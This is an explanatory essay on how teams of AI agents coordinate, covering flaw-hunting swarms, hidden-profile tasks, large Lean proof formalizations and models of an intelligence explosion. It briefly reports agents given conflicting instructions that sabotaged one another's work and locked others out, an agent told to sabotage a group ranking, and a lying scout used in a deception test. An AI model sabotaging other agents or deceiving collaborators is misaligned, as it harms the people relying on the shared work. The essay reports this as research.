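Finding security flaws in software is much easier to divide, because missing one flaw doesn't make it harder to find another. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum, identical instructions and fifteen open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other copies searched alone, each in a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen.

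| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

The team's threefold advantage in these figures partly reflects where it could search. The independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, while the team could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half of the 266 it found were outside the core. Counting only the flaws in the core roughly doubles the team's tokens per flaw, to about 200,000. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable within the same code, which is reasonable given that one of them found only 21 flaws. This comparison may slightly understate the team's efficiency, because its 27 million tokens include those it used to search outside the core.

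The team's larger total may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which Anthropic could also have given to agents working alone. The team used four times as many tokens as the independent agents but still missed nine of the 21 flaws they found. So copies of one model do not always find the same flaws, at least when they start in different places.

### Facts that only one member knows

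Even a team whose members know different things may fail to use that knowledge. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a task called a hidden profile. All the members get some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also gets facts that nobody else has. They can find the right option only by pooling these private facts, and nobody tells them which of their facts are private.

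*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each member knows one further fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has stopped the truck. Together these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. None of the four looks decisive alone, just as neither mention of the late supplier did in the manager's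 forty reports.

*Consilience* (2026) describes how members of human groups are more likely to mention and repeat a fact that several of them know than one that only a single member knows. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact they all know then comes up in 76 per cent of discussions, and a fact only one of them knows comes up in 30 per cent. If each member has one private fact, all four of those facts come up in fewer than one discussion in a hundred.

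On three such tasks, 12.5 per cent of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 per cent did afterwards, compared with 60.4 per cent of people who had all the facts from the start. Copies of GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8 per cent correct before discussion to 23.3 per cent afterwards, while a copy with all the facts scored 73.3 per cent. Li and colleagues then tested fifteen models on 65 tasks. Groups averaged 30.1 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts.

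Groups of three did much better than groups of seven, which hardly gained from talking. But the larger groups were given separate tasks, only five for each size, and groups of six did better than groups of five, so performance may not decline smoothly as groups grow.

The agents could combine the facts once they had them. When Li and colleagues made every agent post everything it knew in the first round, the score of GPT-4.1's groups rose from 4 to 93 per cent on a set of eighteen tasks. Another procedure, which did not mention that anyone had private facts, raised it to 80 per cent. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the favourite might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence before voting. Posting everything is practical when there are a dozen facts, but an agent on a long job reads too much to post it all.

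Better models have narrowed the gap. In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents chose between two options. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

### Averaging the expert away

Teams can also waste an expert's knowledge by compromising after they hear it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of AI agents a classic exercise in which they rank fifteen items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One member received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when the others knew who the expert was, the team's ranking had 82 per cent more error than the expert's alone. In a similar exercise about a fire at sea, the figure was 59 per cent. The agents often proposed a position halfway between the expert's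 and their own, and teams that did this more on the moon task performed worse. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

Teams of eight did worse than teams of two, which simple averaging would explain. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone else ranks it 5th. Averaging would put it 9th in a team of two, 7th in a team of four and 6th in a team of eight. Averaging also protects a team from a member who wants to do harm. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the others did only slightly worse.

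These exercises used two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues gave harder questions to teams that mixed newer models, and report that the teams fell short of their expert by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. They count as the expert whichever member does best on each question. On the hardest set, teams got 28 per cent right, their best member alone got 29 per cent, and at least one member was right on 47.5 per cent. The 41.1 per cent shortfall compares 28 with 47.5. When the researchers told teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams got 36 per cent right, well above their best member. So on these questions the teams did only slightly worse than their best member, and most of the shortfall was a missed chance to do better.

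### The same model with different clients

Copies share a way of thinking, but they don't share an interest if they work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving a group of users who draw on one limited resource. Either a single agent acted for everybody, or each user had an agent and the agents could send one another messages. Groups with separate agents did worse in all four settings. These are the scores for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, as a percentage of the best possible result:

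| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for overnight computing jobs | 64 | 30 |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | 92 | 81 |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 |

In the fourth setting, which involved group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a user's special request about twice as often.

When the agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. In groups of four, 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but in groups of sixteen only 10 per cent did. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs mattered most. Groups of four and eight did better than the single agent when they were given a lead agent with instructions to rank the jobs by value.

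Group orders went wrong because of timing. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it. When Opus 5's failed groups were rerun, they honoured the request 46 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of the time if the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes. They outperformed the single agent once they had firm instructions about booking urgent patients.

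The comparison favours the single agent because it sees every request from the start. People who don't trust one another may also refuse to share an agent. If they refuse, part of this overhead comes from the situation, and better agents wouldn't remove it entirely.

Incompatible instructions can turn this into open conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Each soon took the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, although it might have guessed that they were following orders like its own. Nearly all groups of Mythos 5 copies eventually agreed to a truce, while most groups of the oldest models either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never resolved the conflict.

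### Would a mixed team do better?

An obvious remedy is to build teams from members that think differently. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will come from diverse groups of AI agents because such groups search more widely and don't settle on an answer too soon. They give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept studying bacteria, and by the 1980s they had shown that bacteria were responsible. If everyone had weighed the evidence the same way, the field might have dropped the idea for good.

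Mixing models seems to be a weak way to get this variety. Kohli's judges came from seven families and were still worth little more than two votes, and Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams compromised just as the uniform ones did. *TeamBench* (2026), which tested thirteen models in teams with enforced roles, found that a team with models from several companies could match the best single-company team at about half the cost, though teams of either sort rarely did better than one agent on average.

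Giving copies different starting points is easier and may work better. Anthropic's flaw-hunters found mostly different flaws when they started in different places, and the teams in the last section that shared discoveries were told to start with different approaches. Different starting points help in a search, where one success is enough and somebody can recognize it. They help less in a vote, because copies that start in different places still have the same blind spots.

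Ordering agents to disagree gives mixed results. When Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, the groups' accuracy rose from 23 to 49 per cent. The same change cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89 to 31 per cent, apparently because their agents were already sharing what they knew.

### Training agents to work together

Most of the teams in these experiments were made up of models following written instructions about teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would train agents to divide tasks, start helpers and settle conflicts, with much less need for people to write out fixed roles. Developers once had to tell models to think step by step, until training made that unnecessary, and Epoch expected the same change for teamwork.

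Later results are consistent with the prediction but don't prove it. Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its work, while older models could do only one or neither, and Mythos 5 did far better than its predecessors with hidden profiles. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained either model for teamwork, so they may have improved for other reasons. It also warns that greater intelligence doesn't automatically lead to coordination.

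Training an agent to give more weight to a lone dissenter will help it with hidden profiles, but will also make it easier to deceive. Anthropic tested how easily agents were deceived by having them choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agents could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but nobody had told them to. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Mythos 5 also did best with hidden profiles, so a model can evidently improve at both, by learning when to trust a source and not just how much.

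## What happened when a team grew from dozens of agents to a thousand?

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a thousand copies of an AI had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little over a day. In August, dozens of agents had taken eleven days to do the same. The larger team also wrote fewer tokens. But it had a newer model, different tools and a head start from the smaller team's work, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed.

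The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This takes far more work than the page count suggests, because mathematicians skip steps that seem obvious and rely on centuries of earlier results, few of which exist in Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had five years of funding to formalize this proof with help from others.

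### Keeping track of 29,511 theorems

Anthropic's early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run, which Anthropic published in September, used Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed to divide up such work.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works badly to outline a long proof and let agents fill the gaps in a common set of files. Agents who edit the same files interfere with one another. Lean also rechecks everything that depends on a changed file, even when only the proof of a result has changed, so in large teams the changes have to queue.

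Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and an agent may prove a theorem by assuming other statements that nobody has proved yet. For example, the Sensitivity Conjecture, a theorem about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes, follows from three simpler results. One agent can show that it follows from them while three others each prove one of the results without opening the main proof. Once all the proofs are complete, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Agents can split the smaller results in the same way.

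This produces a graph that links every statement to the smaller ones it rests on. An agent looking for work can query the graph for unproved statements that are ready, so it doesn't have to remember the whole project. The statements serve the same purpose as the interfaces in Parnas's modules. Nobody can edit a statement once it is on the platform, so later changes can't undo finished work.

The graph also removes a lot of waiting. De Prony's workers needed the numbers in the line above, but an agent can use a result as soon as it is stated, before anyone has proved it, so agents can work on the top and bottom of a proof at the same time. Deciding what the statements should be is harder to divide among agents.

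The agents were not very good at predicting how long each part would take. According to Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent discovered on the fourth day that a result another agent had estimated would take a few days relied on a theorem expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major step, and the agents finished it that evening. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though Peng occasionally told the agents what to work on first.

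### Why merging was cheap

When an agent submits a proof, Lean checks that it proves the stated result, so nobody has to read it or ask its author about it. Any valid proof will do. An accepted proof can't disrupt the rest of the project, because other proofs rely only on the statement. The swarms that built a fantasy game had no such protection, so two changes could each work alone and still conflict.

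However, Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If an agent leaves out a condition, the statement may be false, and other agents may waste days trying to prove it. It may also be true but useless. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43 per cent of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics.

The agents therefore still had to check one another's work, but they could concentrate on the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs. In the September project, they usually did this before anyone started on a proof, and caught several false statements early. People need to check only the final theorem and the definitions it uses. If those are right and Lean accepts the whole proof, a badly worded intermediate result may have wasted effort but can't make the conclusion wrong.

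### One lead and 999 helpers

According to Martin (2026), *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, the team in the November run had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing it. Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results already proved in the earlier project.

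Each agent worked on its own branch in Git, a standard version-control program, and submitted finished proofs to the main version, where an automatic grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished.

Agents can use a database to avoid taking the same task without having to discuss it. Suppose two agents both try to start task 412. Each asks the database to mark the task as taken if it is still free. The database finishes handling one request before it starts on the other, so the second agent finds the task already taken and picks another.

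Anthropic told one agent to lead by splitting up the problem and assigning the parts. It told the other 999 to expect work from the lead and to ask when a task was unclear. No human manager directly supervises anywhere near that many people. If the lead had divided the 28.7 hours equally among its helpers, each would have got about 103 seconds, so the helpers must have settled most things through the database or on their own. They must also have split up the statements, since there were nearly seventeen agents for each of the 60.

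One obstacle to larger teams was hardware. When the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with a hundred agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

### How much faster was the larger team?

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
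| Time | 11 days (264 hours) | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Tools for sharing work | Prove2Me | Git and a database |
| Material supplied | The theorem and existing public libraries | Also 59 milestones, definitions, a sketch and 47 proved results |
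| Human direction during the run | Occasional instructions on priorities | None |

The elapsed time fell by a factor of 9.2 (264 ÷ 28.7). Comparing the work per agent depends on how many agents "dozens" means, so the next table gives results for four possible values. We assume every agent ran from start to finish.

| Agents | Agent-hours | Tokens written per agent-hour | Growth in team size by November |
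|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6,336 | 947,000 | 42 times |
| 36 | 9,504 | 631,000 | 28 times |
| 60 | 15,840 | 379,000 | 17 times |
| 96 | 25,344 | 237,000 | 10 times |
| 1,000 (November) | 28,700 | 70,000 | – |

On all four readings, the team's size grew by a larger factor than its speed, so the scaling was sublinear. The November team used fewer agent-hours only if the earlier team had at least 109 agents, which is high for "dozens".

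The lowest reading, 24 agents, is hard to believe because each agent would have had to write 263 tokens a second for eleven days without a break, which is very fast for a large model. With 96 agents, the rate falls to a more ordinary 66 tokens a second. In November, each agent wrote about 19 a second. An agent that writes little may be reading, waiting for Lean to check something, or idle with nothing useful to do, and only the last would mean that the team was too big.

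The November team used fewer tokens in total because its proof was shorter. It wrote about 1,080 tokens for each line of its finished proof, while the September team wrote about 460, or about 570 if the 2.5 million lines of boilerplate in the September proof are left out. The extra tokens per line may have gone to coordination, duplicated attempts or finding neater arguments.

### Why this is not a test of team size

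A better model and the supplied material would each have made a team of any size faster. Only 47 results were supplied, compared with the 29,511 theorems in the September proof, but a few of those 47 could have been among the hardest. The milestones may have helped even more, because choosing them is planning work that a thousand agents can't easily divide, and under Amdahl's law such work limits a large team most.

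Losing Prove2Me and the researcher's guidance probably slowed the November team. So the factor of 9.2 could be larger or smaller than the gain from the extra agents alone. A fair test would give fifty agents the same model, tools and statements as the thousand and time both teams.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues has the same weakness. An earlier project used 30,000 agent runs to formalize a combinatorics textbook in seven days, at an estimated cost of $100,000. On Prove2Me, six agents formalized a different textbook in thirteen days, using two people's subscriptions at about $200 a month each, and produced slightly more code. The six agents ran on newer models, the books were different, and the subscription price doesn't show what the computing cost, so the comparison doesn't establish that nearly all of the 30,000 runs were unnecessary. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the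 effect of better models from that of better coordination.

A Chinese project, FormaTheoria, did compare parallel work with work done one task at a time. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes the system, which is led by researchers at Tsinghua University and has formalized four theorems in group theory. Running independent tasks at the same time made it 4.2 times as fast. The network behind the last theorem contained 30,298 mathematical declarations, and the longest chain in which each depended on the one before had 458. If every declaration took equally long and had to wait for those it depended on, no team could achieve a speedup of more than about 66 (30,298 ÷ 458), so the chain probably didn't limit the speedup to 4.2. A more likely cause is that the system avoided conflicts by making changes one at a time whenever they could affect the whole project.

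### Fifteen thousand pages

Dozens of agents can also handle a much larger proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about a hundred mathematicians wrote some 15,000 pages proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed swarms of dozens of agents for 24 days and produced a complete formal proof of 43.1 million lines. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

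People were more involved than in the Fermat runs. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

Axiom's swarms wrote about 1.8 million lines a day, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic's dozens of agents and 1.6 million for its thousand agents. That ranking mostly shows that line counts are misleading, because the thousand agents did well by writing fewer lines.

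The agents also found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the project had to prove another way. A human reader can miss a faulty step, and other people may then build on it for decades. Lean rejects the step, and the dependency graph shows which later results are affected.

### Ten thousand agents on an unsolved problem

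In these projects, the agents had a human proof to follow. OpenAI used a much larger team on an unsolved problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that, 88 hours after the company launched the first agents, its system proved that a smooth flow can break down. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

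OpenAI first asked some groups of agents to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Meanwhile, nearly a hundred agents took about fifty hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings, and built them into new instructions. People therefore made some of the most important decisions about what the agents should work on.

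The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or 270 for each member of a team of 10,000. A team that size has nearly 50 million pairs. If each message went to a single agent, at least 94 per cent of the pairs never exchanged one. So even a very large team doesn't need all the conversations that Brooks's formula counts.

OpenAI executives put the cost of the effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million. But OpenAI used a stronger internal model, whose running costs are not public. It also didn't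 report giving the same problem to a thousand agents, or a hundred, so we don't know whether the problem needed 10,000.

### Work without a proof checker

All these teams had an exact statement of what they were trying to prove before they began, and could tell when they had succeeded. OpenAI's agents searched for their argument before anyone formalized it, but GPT-6 Astra could then check the whole argument in Lean in another 17 hours. In the formalization projects, Lean could also check each piece separately. A correct proof didn't have to be elegant or match the style of the others.

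Some software comes close to this. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, for $20,000. A compiler has a definite job, and a program can test whether the compiler does it. A web browser also has to be pleasant to use, and Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that a swarm built one that worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

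Product design is harder to divide because the parts have to suit one another and the people who will use them. Suppose one agent designs a budgeting app's screens for people who type in every purchase, while another writes software that imports purchases from the bank. Both parts may pass all their tests, but users will have to type in purchases the app already has. The agents could have avoided this by agreeing on who the app was for, but no checker could have determined whether they had chosen the right customers.

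A business strategy has the same difficulty, and a company has to wait much longer to test its plan. The price it should charge depends on which customers it wants, and both depend on what its factory can make. If the company picks one plan out of ten and loses money, it won't know whether the other nine would have done better.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker is enough only if you only want a valid proof. Most of the September proof is not yet ready for Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Mathlib's maintainers want definitions that other mathematicians can use and code that people can maintain, and someone has to judge whether a thousand agents' contributions meet that standard.

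## Would a thousand times as many AI researchers make research a thousand times faster?

A thousand times as many AI researchers would probably not make research a thousand times faster, because researchers who work at the same time repeat some of one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. Research might become sixteen times faster or several hundred times faster, and nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which. The answer matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, because in most of these forecasts much of the acceleration comes from running more copies.

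### The parallelization exponent

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of technology, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

Growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. *E* is the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The parallelization exponent, *λ*, converts the number of researchers into effective effort, much as the exponent for open-source teams related team size to output.

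Suppose a research group of constant size would need 100 years to reach some level of technology. With a thousand times as many researchers:

| *λ* | Effective effort | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 times | 6 years 4 months |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 1 year 7 months |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 7 months |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 5 weeks |

The values 0.4 and 0.75 are only examples. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 0.6.

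The other exponent, *β*, describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If *β* is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once *A* has quadrupled. This problem is separate from duplicated work, though people often confuse the two, and it affects even a researcher working alone. Suppose two agents separately discover that a model trains faster if it sees easy examples first. The second discovery adds nothing, and a shared log of experiments could have prevented the duplication. Once everyone knows the trick, the next one may take longer to find, and a shared log would not change that.

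The times in the table stay the same relative to the original 100 years even if ideas get harder, because both groups have to get through the same ideas to reach the same level. But the larger group reaches the harder ideas earlier, so its growth rate soon starts to fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in models of this kind, a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing exponentially.

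### Why *λ* is hard to measure

Researchers can observe how quickly a technology has improved and how quickly the number of people working on it has grown. If both have grown steadily, the extra effort must have just made up for the harder ideas, and the equation gives:

*r* = *λ* ÷ *β* = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of researchers

So the historical data determine the ratio, *r*, but not *λ*. If the number of researchers grew by 20 per cent a year and efficiency by 28 per cent, *r* would be 1.4. A *λ* of 0.4 with a *β* of 0.29 would explain this as well as a *λ* of 0.75 with a *β* of 0.54. The first pair implies that a thousand times as many researchers would supply 16 times the effort, and the second implies 178 times.

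Even *r* is uncertain. Epoch AI's best data was for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, using the number of tests to measure effort. Its central estimates for computer vision and three other kinds of software were above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate, and none was clearly different from 1. Its estimate for the US economy as a whole was about 0.25.

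To measure *λ* separately, researchers would need a case where the number of people in a field changed suddenly while the field's problems stayed the same. The studies of open-source projects come closer to this than the growth data do, because they compare large and small teams. In the best of these studies, doubling a team raised output by 40 to 70 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.8. But that study measured changes to code, not discoveries, and its teams were human. Davidson and Houlden say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for the value of *λ*.

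### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

If AI did all the research on AI, better software would also mean more researchers. A company that made its software twice as efficient could run twice as many copies on the same chips. The number of researchers would then rise in proportion to *A*, and Jones's equation becomes:

Growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>

Each improvement speeds up the next when *λ* is larger than *β*, so that *r* is above 1, and progress slows down when *λ* is smaller. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that *r* is probably above 1 because AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The paper also considers limited computing for experiments and the time needed to train each new model as obstacles.

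Davidson and Houlden simulated how large such an explosion might be. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. The company can therefore do far more thinking but has no more computing power for experiments. To account for this, in one calculation they raise the amount of thinking to the power 0.5. They also raise the number of copies to the power 0.6 because the copies work in parallel, but they apply no such penalty to speed. Having 30 times as many copies makes software progress 2.8 times as fast (30<sup>0.3</sup>), and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by a further 5.5 (30<sup>0.5</sup>).

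The same formula shows how much it matters whether extra thinking comes from numbers or from speed. All three rows provide 900 times as much thinking:

| For each human researcher | Software progress |
|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 7.7 times as fast |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 times as fast |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 30 times as fast |

By this formula, a thousand copies of each researcher at human speed would make software progress only about eight times as fast.

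*λ* also affects how quickly progress accelerates afterwards. Each time software doubles in quality, the time to the next doubling changes as follows:

Next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup>

In this formula, *p* is *λ* multiplied by the 0.5 for limited computing, or 0.3 in the central case. With their central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, each doubling takes 3.4 per cent less time than the one before, and the pace doubles after 20 doublings. It would double after 10 if *p* were 0.6, and after 40 if *p* were 0.15. (In the full simulation, *r* also falls as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually stops.)

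Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates in less than a year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten years' worth in that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

How they arrived at their central value of *r* shows why. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raised it to about 4 in two steps, and then lowered it to 1.2 in three more. In one step they doubled the figure because better training methods also make each copy more capable. Without that step, *r* would have been 0.6, and progress would have slowed down after the initial jump.

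A later model suggests that an explosion may not need such high returns to software research alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let progress in one field help research in others, and let higher output pay for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the equations give infinite growth. The model has broken down by then, so the result doesn't show what the economy would do.

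*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is more sceptical about today's systems. It calculates that Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive. A rough estimate from two years of AI progress suggests that the real gain is smaller, though the paper says the figure is still poorly known.

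### A ceiling on working in parallel

Jones's equation implies that a company can speed up research as much as it likes by adding researchers, however small *λ* is. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots, whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and try again, so no number of engineers with today's tools could finish in ten minutes. But if the present staff would need a year and *λ* is 0.6, the equation implies that 74 million times as many engineers would finish in ten minutes.

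Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which is whatever allows people or agents to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. For the robot factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell mentions the agent teams that Anthropic has developed. The scarcer input sets the pace:

Effective research = the smaller of (available researchers, researchers that current tools can use)

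If a company runs five million agents but its tools can use only one million, the other four million add nothing. Amdahl's law also puts a ceiling on the speedup, but for a task that never changes. Trammell's ceiling rises as the tools improve, so what matters is how fast it rises once AI does the research:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens, but takes longer.
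- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make research permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell expects the ceiling to jump once, perhaps by a lot, when AI replaces human researchers, because copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. But a growing population of copies could soon reach even a much higher ceiling. Suppose human methods can make use of at most 10,000 researchers and AI methods a million. If the number of copies doubled every three months, which is how fast Davidson and Houlden assume software has been improving, it would grow from 10,000 to a million in 20 months. If software improved eight times as fast, which is their central guess for the initial speed-up, the same growth would take two and a half months.

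If Trammell is right that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit until now, past growth can't show how high the ceiling is. But the ceiling could matter even for forecasts that cover only a few years. Davidson and Houlden describe an explosion that begins with 30,000 AI researchers and ends with 30 million, far more than anyone has reported using on one problem.

Trammell does not claim that the ceiling would prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on adding more researchers. Each copy could become more intelligent, and copies won't leave to found competing companies. Future systems might differ more in how they think than people do, although today's copies make very similar mistakes.

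Copies could also get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill that AI researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compared the taste of AI systems and human experts, then put the results into a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model. This raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone was enough to keep progress accelerating from 51 to 88 per cent. If that is right, a company could reach the limit on useful copies and still see its research accelerate. The 88 per cent figure depends on assumptions about the parts of taste that the study didn't measure.

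To find the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

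A fixed period has a drawback, because the larger groups will get further and therefore face harder ideas. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same efficiency would avoid this:

*λ* = log(speedup) ÷ log(growth in the number of agents)

If ten agents took 40 hours and a thousand took 4, *λ* would be 0.5 over that range (log 10 ÷ log 100). If ten thousand also took 4 hours, the groups would have reached the ceiling. The two Fermat runs can't be used for this test because they differed in much more than the number of agents.

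### Speed or intelligence?

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running more agents helps a company solve many problems sooner but does much less to help it solve harder ones. He says experiments show that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

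Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that the more agents and computing power a company puts into a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets.

Adding agents should bring small gains when they work separately and somebody picks the best result. The best of a hundred attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, by the earlier bell-curve formula, and the best of a billion is only about 6.1 above it. Copies that tend to make the same mistakes would gain even less.

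Naam compares the experiments with the models in two charts, one running to 100 agents and the other extended to a billion, and uses each curve's gain from one agent to ten as the unit. How much the second chart can show depends on how precisely the results for small teams pick out one curve. The table applies the same unit to five possible curves:

| Curve | Gain with 100 agents | Gain with a billion agents |
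|---|---|---|
| Best of many independent attempts | 1.6 | 4 |
| Same gain from every tenfold increase | 2 | 9 |
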